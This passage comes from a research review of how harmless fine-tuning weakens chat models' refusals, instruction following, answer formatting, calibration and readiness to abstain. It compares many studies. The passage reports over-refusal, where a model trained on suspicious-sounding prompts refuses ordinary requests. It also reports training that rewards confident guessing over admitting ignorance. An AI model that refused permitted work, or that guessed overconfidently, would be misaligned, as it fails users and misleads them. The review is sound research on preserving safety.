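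The measured changes could have a similar origin. Safety training makes refusals likely, which shrinks their gradients, and the gradients grow again when fine-tuning on Alpaca makes refusals unlikely. The SciQ figure would have risen less just because the model still answered most questions correctly. In that case, the contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 would be another measure of the difference in test scores, not an explanation of it. But this can't fully account for the changes, because a drop in the probability of refusal doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter.

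### Reading and transplanting the internal state

A model computes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector. The logit lens is a technique that takes this vector partway through and feeds it directly into the model's output step, to see which tokens it already favours. Guo and colleagues applied it to the first token of the reply and calculated a margin after each layer:

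margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

In Align-10k, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the refusal score never exceeded it. This supports the idea that fine-tuning outweighs the tendency to refuse instead of erasing it. It doesn't establish that the surviving tendency came from safety training, because pretrained models also refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that chat training strengthens a mechanism that two of the pretrained models it tested already had.

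To test for a cause, Guo and colleagues ran both models on the same prompt, copied the vector after one layer from one model into the other, and measured how much of the difference in margin transferred. The effect was larger in later layers. Copying the last layer's vector from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's margin. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance. They take this to mean that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

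The result doesn't support such a specific conclusion. The vector after the last layer already reflects the computation of all the earlier layers, and only a normalisation and the output matrix are needed to turn it into token scores. Transplanting it would carry over nearly the whole margin even if fine-tuning had changed only the middle of the network. For the same reason, later transplants will usually have larger effects. A sudden jump at the last layer would be better evidence, because it would mean that the fine-tuned last layer could shift a vector from the safe model towards compliance.

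### Recovery with 10 or 50 refusals

Guo and colleagues then retrained the damaged models on a few safety examples. Ten were enough to bring ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. They take this quick recovery as a sign that fine-tuning had left the models' knowledge of harm intact. But the models may instead have learned refusal again from scratch, as Llama-2 may have done from the ten refusals that Zheng and colleagues used.

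They also tried to avoid that ambiguity by starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which leaves the weights unchanged. In the models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, this cut Align-256's ASR from 85.7 to 34.9 percent and Align-10k's from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. They argue that the models must still have had their safety knowledge, because a fixed phrase adds none.

But a phrase of this kind also works on models that never had safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues made pretrained models begin their replies with "I apologize", and harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 14.4 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 14.1 percent in Gemma-7B. A refusal usually follows an opening apology, and a model can learn this pattern from pretraining. Align-256 benefited less from its phrase than either of these pretrained models did, so its recovery is not evidence that its safety training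 survived, though the much stronger result for Align-10k may be.

A model that refuses everything also has an ASR of zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama to give one fixed refusal to 1,000 harmless instructions that they had reworded to sound suspicious. The model then refused every harmful request in AdvBench and all 200 ordinary instructions in a separate test. When they trained it on 154 different refusals instead of one, it still refused 66.5 percent of the ordinary instructions. This training was much heavier than training on 10 or 50 examples, and it directly taught the model to refuse harmless requests, so the recovered models may not refuse ordinary requests as often.

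Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models on knowledge, but not on harmless requests. Most scores changed by only a few points, except on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. In that setting, the 50 safety examples lowered Align-10k's score from 66.5 to 55.8 percent in the Llama version and from 78.6 to 65.5 percent in the Qwen version. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the Llama version lost nearly two thirds of its remaining margin above chance.

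## Loss of instruction following, answer format and conversational quality

Guo and colleagues found that light training damaged refusals more than knowledge. But harmless fine-tuning can damage instruction following and answer format about as badly as refusals. *InstructReplay* has the most detailed measurements of this damage. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence taught new facts to three small chat models, then tested how well the models still worked as assistants.

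### Three chat models trained on short answers

The researchers trained two copies each of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, one on 9,600 question-answer pairs about energy and engineering and the other on 9,600 pairs drawn from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Full fine-tuning took 300 steps in batches of 32 at a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the rate Guo and colleagues used. The table gives the scores in percent. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval+ contains short programming tasks.

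| Model | Stage | IFEval | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval+ | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | Before | 70.8 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 51.6 | 59.3 |
| SmolLM3 | After engineering | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 34.4 | 57.5 |
| SmolLM3 | After biomedicine | 9.2 | 26.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 | Before | 80.8 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 | After engineering | 37.5 | 62.0 | 41.1 | 31.3 | 72.6 |
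| Qwen3 | After biomedicine | 47.5 | 61.0 | 50.7 | 15.6 | 74.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Before | 68.3 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | After engineering | 23.3 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 70.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | After biomedicine | 33.3 | 28.0 | 3.7 | 20.3 | 69.5 |

Scores fell on every test that required a written answer, by 35 points on average. MMLU scores, which here depended only on how likely the model rated each answer option, changed by less than 3 points.

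With a floor of zero, the six copies kept between 0.13 and 0.59 of their IFEval scores, averaging 0.38. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the original Llama and Qwen releases kept 0.26 and 0.39 of their safety after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Instruction following can therefore fall about as far as refusals do, although the six copies were trained at a lower learning rate and for 12 times as many steps. The training data probably matters too, since plain factual questions, unlike Alpaca's instructions, include no requirements about format or wording. The IFEval sample was also small, at 120 prompts.

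The researchers list safety behaviour among the things they did not test. Refusal scores for the same six copies would have allowed a fair comparison of the two skills, because the training data exercised neither.

One IFEval task is to write a letter, entirely in lower case, urging a friend to vote. Before the biomedical training, SmolLM3 wrote a suitable letter of 155 words. Afterwards, it replied "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The capital P broke the lower-case rule. With a lower-case p, the reply would presumably have passed the automatic check even though it isn't a letter, so IFEval understates the damage in cases like this.

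The losses varied a good deal by type of instruction. These are average percentages of instructions followed.

| Type of instruction | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required opening or ending | 89.7 | 12.8 |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 100.0 | 23.6 |
| Reply in a given language | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Combinations, such as giving two answers | 72.9 | 10.4 |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 89.8 | 35.2 |
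| Keywords | 81.8 | 50.8 |
| Upper or lower case | 84.1 | 63.8 |
| Length | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Punctuation | 90.5 | 81.0 |

The models lost least on instructions about length and punctuation, where short replies have an advantage because an eight-word reply stays under most length limits and seldom needs a comma. The figure for languages is based on only five instructions per model.

### Shorter replies and unreadable answers

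The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. Fine-tuning made the models' replies shorter across tasks, closer to the style of the training answers. The median IFEval reply shrank from 190 words to 20, and the median MATH-500 solution from 242 to 42.

Across the 60 models that the researchers fine-tuned by ten different methods, those whose median reply shortened more also tended to lose more accuracy. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if ranking the models by shortening and by accuracy loss gave the same order, was 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on mathematics and 0.84 on the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles.

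Brevity can explain only some of the failures, because longer replies also failed more often. On IFEval prompts that the original model had passed, the fine-tuned models failed about 20 percent of the time when their reply was close to the original length, 70 percent when it was less than a quarter as long, and 49 percent when it was more than a quarter longer. This is only a correlation, since a method that disturbs a model less will tend to preserve both the length of its replies and their accuracy.

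On BIG-Bench Hard, most of the loss seems to come from the format of the answers. The scoring program could not read 96 of 1,620 answers (6 percent) before fine-tuning and 721 (45 percent) after it. Correct answers fell from 1,154 to 571, but accuracy among the readable answers fell only from 76 to 64 percent. If the 721 unreadable answers had been right as often as the readable ones, the models would have lost 125 correct answers instead of 583, so format would account for nearly four fifths of the loss. This estimate is rough, because the unreadable answers may have come from harder questions. The models may have lost the rest because they left out their working, as in the arithmetic losses in *TRACE*.

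A model can get better at a subject while getting worse at following format constraints. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that went from answering 40.6 percent of mathematics questions correctly to 65.0 percent but no longer followed format constraints. Another model, a Qwen3-8B, acknowledged 99.6 percent of queries that were not about food before training on nutrition and 10.7 percent afterward. General capabilities in that work fell by an average of 33.2 points.

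### Learning the facts and keeping the habits

The loss of instruction following was not the price of learning new facts. In *InstructReplay*, each original model first answered 9,600 general instructions. The researchers then added a second term to the training loss:

loss = loss on the new facts + 0.25 × average KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability distribution for the next token, p is the distribution of the model in training, and the average is taken over the saved answers. The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀, and is zero when they match. With this term, IFEval scores fell by 2.6 points on average instead of 44.9, and the models learned as many new facts as without it.

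The same penalty had almost no effect when the researchers applied it to the short factual answers, and IFEval still fell by 43.3 points. That version covered only about a tenth as many tokens, which may explain part of the difference. When they applied it to as many tokens as in the successful version, but in text that the original model had generated without any prompt or chat format, IFEval fell by 14.2 points. A penalty therefore mainly protects behaviour in the kind of context where it applies. The general instructions also included tasks much like those in the tests, so the result doesn't show that replay would protect a behaviour missing from the replayed answers, as refusals may have been.

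LoRA gave weaker protection. It roughly halved the average loss across the five benchmarks, from 28.1 to 13.7 points, but the models learned only a third as much.

### Conversational quality after supervised training and reinforcement learning

Conversational quality fell even more in some of the experiments in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks: IFEval-style instruction following, MMLU questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

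Each model was trained in two ways. In supervised training, it imitated correct answers written by the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In reinforcement learning, it wrote five answers to each prompt, and the training made the correct ones more likely. The table gives win rates (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary chat requests.

| Model | Training method | Before | After instructions | After MMLU | After Countdown |
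| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Supervised | 41.6 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 41.6 | 43.1 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen | Supervised | 36.5 | 22.5 | 19.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 34.6 |

The supervised runs lasted two epochs, or at most about 310 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000005. That was enough training on Countdown to wipe out both models' win rates. After Llama was trained on the instruction task, its score on that task rose by 25.2 points, but its win rate nearly halved. Obeying checkable constraints and writing a good reply are evidently separate skills, and training on one doesn't preserve the other.

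Chen and colleagues also ran two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but they report the results only as part of an average over five tests. The paper therefore doesn't directly compare safety with conversational quality, though the averages allow some inferences.

After supervised training on MMLU, Llama's scores fell by an average of 38.5 points, or 192.5 points in total over the five tests. Llama must have started no higher than 74.8 percent on IFEval and 39.6 percent on Countdown, because training on those tasks later raised its scores by 25.2 and 60.4 points. Even if both scores fell to zero, about 78 points of the total must have come from mathematics and safety. Llama almost certainly lost some of those points on safety, because the three newer models in the first table scored at most 71 percent on a sample of the same mathematics test.

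Qwen's run on the instruction task suggests the opposite, that safety held up better than conversational quality. Its five scores fell by an average of 5.6 points, or 28 in total. If none of the other three scores rose, the two safety scores fell by an average of at most 14 points. Qwen's win rate also fell by 14 points, from 36.5 to 22.5 percent, a retained share of 0.62. With zero as the floor for both, safety would have retained a larger share if Qwen had started above about 37 percent on the safety tests. But a gain in mathematics or Countdown could have hidden a larger loss of safety, and the separate scores are needed to rule that out.

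### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed answer, however unlikely the model was to write it. Reinforcement learning works only with answers that the model already produces. Chen and colleagues start from a standard result about what it aims for. If a penalty of strength β discourages the model from leaving its original distribution π₀, the best distribution it can reach is

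π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct answer gets the same multiplier, so the correct answers keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a model gives a full explanation with the right result 30 percent of the time, only the right result 10 percent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. With a small β, ideal reinforcement learning would nearly eliminate the wrong answers and leave about 75 percent full explanations and 25 percent bare results, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Supervised training on bare results would push their share towards 100 percent. Both methods would make the model more accurate, but only supervised training would change its style.

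Chen and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which penalises the model π for missing anything in the target π*. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which penalises the model for producing anything outside the target. In a simulation with bell curves, when the model had a single peak, the reinforcement learning objective caused it to lose slightly more of its overlap with the old behaviour than the supervised objective did (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had one peak for old behaviour and another for new, the supervised objective caused a loss of 0.12, while the reinforcement learning objective left the old peak largely intact. Chen and colleagues think two peaks are closer to a real language model. Even then, reinforcement learning caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already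 did.

The experiments with real models are better evidence than the simulation. Removing the penalty for moving away from π₀ made little difference in most runs. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler learning algorithm, also forgot little, though they learned less. All these methods train the model on its current outputs. Models trained with supervised learning also forgot little when they generated new training answers at the start of each epoch.

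Llama-3.2-1B lost other skills even when it trained on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, which it had written once, before training. Its other scores fell by 34.6 points on average, compared with 28.9 points when it trained on a larger model's answers and 0.3 points with reinforcement learning.

This seems to conflict with Fraser and colleagues, who found that training on a model's own answers did far less damage to safety, and with the success of replay in *InstructReplay*. The prompts are a likely reason for the difference. Llama-3.2-1B answered only questions from its new task, whereas the models in the other two studies answered general instructions and so were trained on ordinary conversation.

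The source of the answers also matters. When the Beijing researchers kept the general instructions but replaced the models' own answers with answers from a dataset, average forgetting rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points. SmolLM3 picked up some of that dataset's formatting and lost 18.2 points on MMLU in one run, but removing one obvious formatting fault from the data didn't restore the score.

### Format changes first

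Researchers described this copying of answer format, which they call format specialization, before most chat assistants existed. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a pretrained model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with "True" and "False" as the only permitted answers. After 300 steps, the model answered 90 percent of trivia questions with one of those two words. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99 percent of requests for a German translation.

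One experiment tested when fine-tuning teaches answer format by comparing the gradient from the real training data with the gradient from the same data with shuffled labels. The shuffled data still taught the model to write "True" or "False", but no longer taught it which was right. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction at the first step, with a cosine similarity close to 1, which fell to about 0.2 after 400 steps. Format dominates early training because every example has the same format, whereas the correct label varies from one example to the next.

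To remedy this, they had a removable part of the model learn the format. They first trained a few artificial vectors placed before the input, with the model's weights frozen, and then trained the weights with those vectors attached. Once they removed the vectors, the model performed much better on unrelated tasks than after ordinary fine-tuning. Because mT5 had only been pretrained, this experiment concerns its general ability to follow a prompt, not habits from post-training.

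*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports on small models that learned sequences from an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models soon stopped showing the old behaviour, but the internal features that supported it deteriorated only after much longer training.

*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same separation in Llama-2-7B-Chat by posing each question in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model had to continue a statement such as "The capital city of Japan is", while in the instruction form it had to give the number of the right option in a list. After LoRA training on six of the *TRACE* tasks, one after another, accuracy on general questions fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form and rose by 1.93 in the knowledge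 form. The model still had the facts but had become worse at using them as instructed.

They then searched for the internal signal that specifies which task the model should carry out. They gave the model worked examples of a task, found the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose outputs most affected the answer, and added up those heads' average outputs to get what they call an instruction vector. On a set of common-sense questions, inserting this vector into the original model raised accuracy from 24 to 68 percent when the prompt contained no examples. In a different setting where the model did well, removing it cut accuracy from 52 percent to zero.

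The instruction vector changed little as the model forgot, and reinserting it restored much of the lost performance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns that overshadow the old ones. The recovery alone would be weak evidence for this, because the inserted vector brings in information about the task from outside, just as starting a response with an apology can make even a pretrained model refuse. The small change in the vector is better evidence. If they are right, the model keeps the ability to follow instructions but that ability no longer determines its output, which is much like what Guo and colleagues propose for refusals.

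Fine-tuning a model on a narrow answer format can also distort measurements of its safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice science and yes-or-no reading questions answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the model that judged safety, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although they gave the user nothing harmful. For one Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose as the replies became less coherent. The GPT-4 judge in *TRACE* would more likely have treated a single letter as harmless, so the same loss of format could make safety look worse in one study and better in another.

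### Ending a reply, system prompts and several turns

Some fine-tuned chat models also end their responses too soon. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes one that cut off about a third of its stories and left jokes without a punchline. When asked for a joke, it wrote only "Why did the scarecrow win an award?"

Models that reason at length before answering can have the opposite problem and run out of tokens. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a reasoning model trained on medical data with no harmful examples ran out at least once on 30 percent of the test prompts, while the unmodified model almost never did. With entirely harmful medical data, the figure was 40 percent, but the difference was too small to show that the two datasets had different effects. A Llama model without a reasoning phase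 never ran out.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, a 30-billion-parameter model hit its 16,384-token limit on 24.9 percent of responses. In some cases it found the correct answer early and then looped, repeating the Cantonese for "but wait". The 8-billion-parameter version hit the limit on only 2.7 percent of responses, yet its average score fell by 20.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the larger model. Later reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss at both sizes.

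A fault in the training program can cause the same failure to stop without any forgetting. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) traces one such case to continued pretraining. Each document in the data ended with a marker, but the program left that marker out of the loss, so the model was never trained to produce it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model often gave the right answer but kept writing and was marked wrong. If a fine-tuned chat model no longer stops, experimenters should therefore check whether the training loss included the end-of-reply marker.

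Evidence about system prompts is limited to safety. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) varies the prompt template, the fixed text and formatting around a user's request. One fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10.8 percent of AdvBench requests when tested with the template used for its fine-tuning, and to less than 1 percent with each of four others. AdvBench is a lenient test, since another fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 0.26 percent of its requests but 11.0 percent of those in a harder set. Still, part of the safety loss evidently depended on the template. The paper recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model goes into use.

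That experiment doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model still follows system prompts about other things, such as which language to use or what to keep confidential. No one seems to have published a measurement of that, or a separate measurement of how harmless fine-tuning affects multi-turn conversation. MT-Bench includes a follow-up request in each conversation, but Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a single score for both turns.

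## Calibration and the readiness to say "I don't know"

A fine-tuned model can answer in the right format even when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The mismatch can appear in the probability the model assigns to an answer, in the confidence it states in words ("I'm 90 percent sure"), or in a failure to abstain (say "I don't know") when it should. Fine-tuning can change any of these without changing the others, and only abstention closely resembles refusal.

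### Calibration error

The weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, usually called expected calibration error (ECE), has this formula:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in confidence group m, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90 percent confidence to 60 answers, and 45 of them (75 percent) are right. It assigns 60 percent confidence to the other 40, and 24 of them (60 percent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

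A model can have a low calibration error without knowing much. If it guesses on every four-option question and reports 25 percent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration error also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the example became 5 points more confident in every answer, its error would rise to 14 points, but its more confident answers would still be correct more often.

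### Post-training makes calibration worse

Calibration belongs in a comparison with refusal only if post-training supplies it, and the evidence suggests that post-training makes it worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, the pretrained versions had an average calibration error of 6.2 points, based on the probabilities they gave to the answer options. The instruction-tuned versions answered more questions correctly, but their average calibration error was 19.3 points, and it rose to 22.0 when the prompt used the models' usual chat format.

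A model that lost all its post-training should therefore become better calibrated, at least by this measure. The retained share is meaningless for a skill that starts below its floor, and a rise in calibration error after harmless fine-tuning can't count as forgetting something post-training taught.

Stated confidence looks more promising because, like refusal, it is a written behaviour. But it was also worse calibrated in the instruction-tuned models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points in the pretrained models and 61 in the instruction-tuned ones. These errors are so large partly because the test presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. Three in four of these answers were wrong, so a model that always claimed certainty would have an error of 75 points. Attributing the same answers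 to the user lowered the models' confidence by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Part of the overconfidence evidently comes from a tendency to endorse whatever appears in the model's own turn.

Developers can deliberately train a model's stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that cut highly confident errors by more than a factor of ten, apparently by drawing on a signal that the pretrained model already had. Such a model's stated confidence would be a fair skill to compare with refusal, but the fine-tuning experiments below didn't start from models trained this way.

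### What further fine-tuning does to confidence

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of 12 confidence scores, six models and three tasks: translation into Afrikaans, reading questions and school mathematics. The scores come from token probabilities or from the agreement between repeated answers. The paper uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks the answers, not calibration error. The ratio is computed by discarding answers, starting with the least confident, and tracking the quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means perfect ranking, and zero means ranking no better than chance.

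Fine-tuning lowered the ratio in 112 combinations and raised it in 104. Of these changes, 43 decreases and 47 increases were statistically significant. In ten-epoch runs, the ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next.

The even split is probably largely an artefact. Two of the 12 scores are average token probability and average token entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, so its sign must be reversed before it can be used as a measure of confidence. For the small model BART on reading questions, the ratio rose by 0.626 with probability and fell by 0.638 with entropy, and similar opposite changes appear throughout the results. In another test, probability had a 0.687 chance of ranking one of Qwen's correct answers above an incorrect one, and entropy had a 0.317 chance. These add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if one score ranked the answers backwards. If the sign of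 entropy was never reversed, the same improvement was counted once as a rise and once as a fall.

With token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 model-task pairs. Four of the five declines were in mathematics. These four are hard to interpret because some of the models couldn't do the task before training, so their original confidence meant little. The ratio fell between the first and last epochs in 110 combinations, but only two of those declines were significant.

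One result doesn't depend on the sign of entropy. After training on reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B became more confident without a matching gain in quality on 51 percent of the test answers, and the reverse happened on 12 percent. In an example from the paper, a model answered a question about lightning correctly with a confidence of 0.39 before fine-tuning and incorrectly with a confidence of 0.70 afterwards.

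In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) traced overconfidence to training on facts the model already knows. They sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew, and was somewhat worse even when only a fifth were known. When all were known, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85 percent for both right and wrong answers.

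Confidence keeps rising because training lowers the loss by making the model more confident even in answers it already gets right. The loss on a correct answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. This higher confidence also spreads to questions the model gets wrong. Adding a penalty on overconfidence for examples the model already knew cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 57 percent on average.

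Fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's calibration through a different process from the one that weakens its refusals. Every training example directly affects the model's confidence in its answers, but none contains a harmful request.

### Abstention as a parallel to refusal

Abstention and refusal both mean declining to answer, and ordinary task data contain no examples of either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts expressing uncertainty or pointing out a false premise as abstention. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and a Llama model judges whether each reply abstains. On a sample checked by hand, the judge was right 88 percent of the time.

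They also tested Tülu 3, a series of models with a public checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Supervised training and preference training both tended to raise abstention above the level of the pretrained Llama model. But on questions whose context left out a necessary detail, abstention dropped sharply during supervised training. A final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered abstention. So post-training does install some of this behaviour, although its last stage can remove part of it.

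*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that instruction tuning raised abstention in smaller Gemma models too, but some of the increase was on questions that had an answer. Models can therefore abstain too often, just as they can over-refuse, so part of a fall in the abstention rate may be an improvement.

*AbstentionBench* includes BBQ, the test of stereotyped answers on which Ung and colleagues found their largest safety loss. If the model they tested had mostly stopped choosing "unknown", then the best-known evidence that safety training is fragile partly reflects a drop in abstention.

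### How much abstention survives

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *SEAT*. They taught Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts about invented contracts, invented authors or recent news, until the models could repeat them almost perfectly. They then asked the models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of a sport called "ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a reply as abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and showed that the model had understood the question. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as abstention.

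| Training method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Replay | 80.6 | 48.7 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| SEAT | 95.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

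Kevin Farrell announced Pope Francis's death on 21 April 2025. When asked whose death Farrell announced that day, the original Llama said it didn't know. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." The copy fine-tuned with LoRA answered "Ringo Starr's."

Shen and colleagues checked beforehand that both models could abstain on such questions, but they don't give a starting score. With a floor of zero, the retained share after full fine-tuning is zero whatever the starting score was. That is lower than the share of refusal retained in any of Guo and colleagues' runs, calculated with the same floor. The contrast is greatest with LoRA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 0.98 of its safety after LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, but it abstained on at most 15.2 percent of the imaginary questions after separate LoRA training at a twentieth of the learning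 rate.

But the two kinds of training data are not equally harmless to the behaviour under test. Before fine-tuning, the original Llama correctly answered "I don't know" to questions about invented contracts. Each training example replaced that reply with a confident factual answer. The equivalent for refusal would be training the model to answer harmful requests helpfully, which would not count as benign. The number of epochs isn't stated either, and memorising hundreds of facts at such a low learning rate probably took many passes.

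The SEAT method updates only a fifth of the weights. It also substitutes random names into the training questions and penalizes the model when its replies to them depart from the original model's. Updating a random fifth of the weights without the penalty kept Llama's abstention rate at 80.6 percent after the contract training. But in one sample reply, a model trained this way invented a delivery address for a contract it had never seen. Models may stop abstaining first on questions that resemble the new data.

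SEAT's penalty gives the new model practice at answering "I don't know", although Shen and colleagues say that the method needs no alignment data. The original model usually gives that answer when asked about a made-up name, and the penalty trains the new model to match it.

### Mathematics and reasoning

Training on mathematics problems seems a fairer test, because the problems have answers and involve no invented facts. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on word problems with missing or contradictory information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30 percent of these before training and 8 percent after. It therefore kept 0.27 of its original rate, close to the 0.26 of its refusals that Llama kept after 100 Alpaca examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct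 answered "I don't know" to none of them after training. The scoring accepted only an exact "I don't know" in a box, so a model that explained what was missing in other words got no credit.

This training also favoured guessing over abstaining. Every problem had a correct answer, which received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both received 0. A guess with even a 5 percent chance of being right therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left conversational quality almost unchanged, but it evidently doesn't protect a behaviour that the reward discourages.

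Replacing 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward, raised Qwen's abstention rate to 85 percent. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 85 percent, compared with 90 percent after ordinary training. It also abstained on 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model had become too ready to abstain on factual questions it could answer.

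Kirichenko and colleagues found a smaller loss in two larger models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1 Distill (70 billion weights) and s1.1 (32 billion) abstained 24 percent less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such training is meant to improve performance. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the final answer was definite. A system prompt that described when to abstain recovered some of the loss.

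### Whether the model still recognises what it can't answer

That pattern suggests that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to express uncertainty more than its ability to recognize it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Classifiers trained on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had left the internal distinction largely unchanged.

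Shen and colleagues' plots of the last layer seem to contradict this, because the two kinds of question overlapped completely after full fine-tuning. But the plots show only a few directions, whereas a classifier can use all of them. Their models were also trained on invented facts, which may have blurred a distinction that training on HotpotQA left intact.

The other argument in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* is that honesty recovered after only 60 steps of training on "I don't know" examples. The paper's own results weaken this argument. Over five tests, this kind of training raised the average F1 score from 52.0 to 70.6. (F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified.) But a model that always said "I don't know" would score 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.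 The gap between the trained model's abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions also grew only from 31.1 to 33.4 points, so the model mostly abstained more often on both kinds. The same doubt applies to the quick return of refusals in Guo and colleagues' models.

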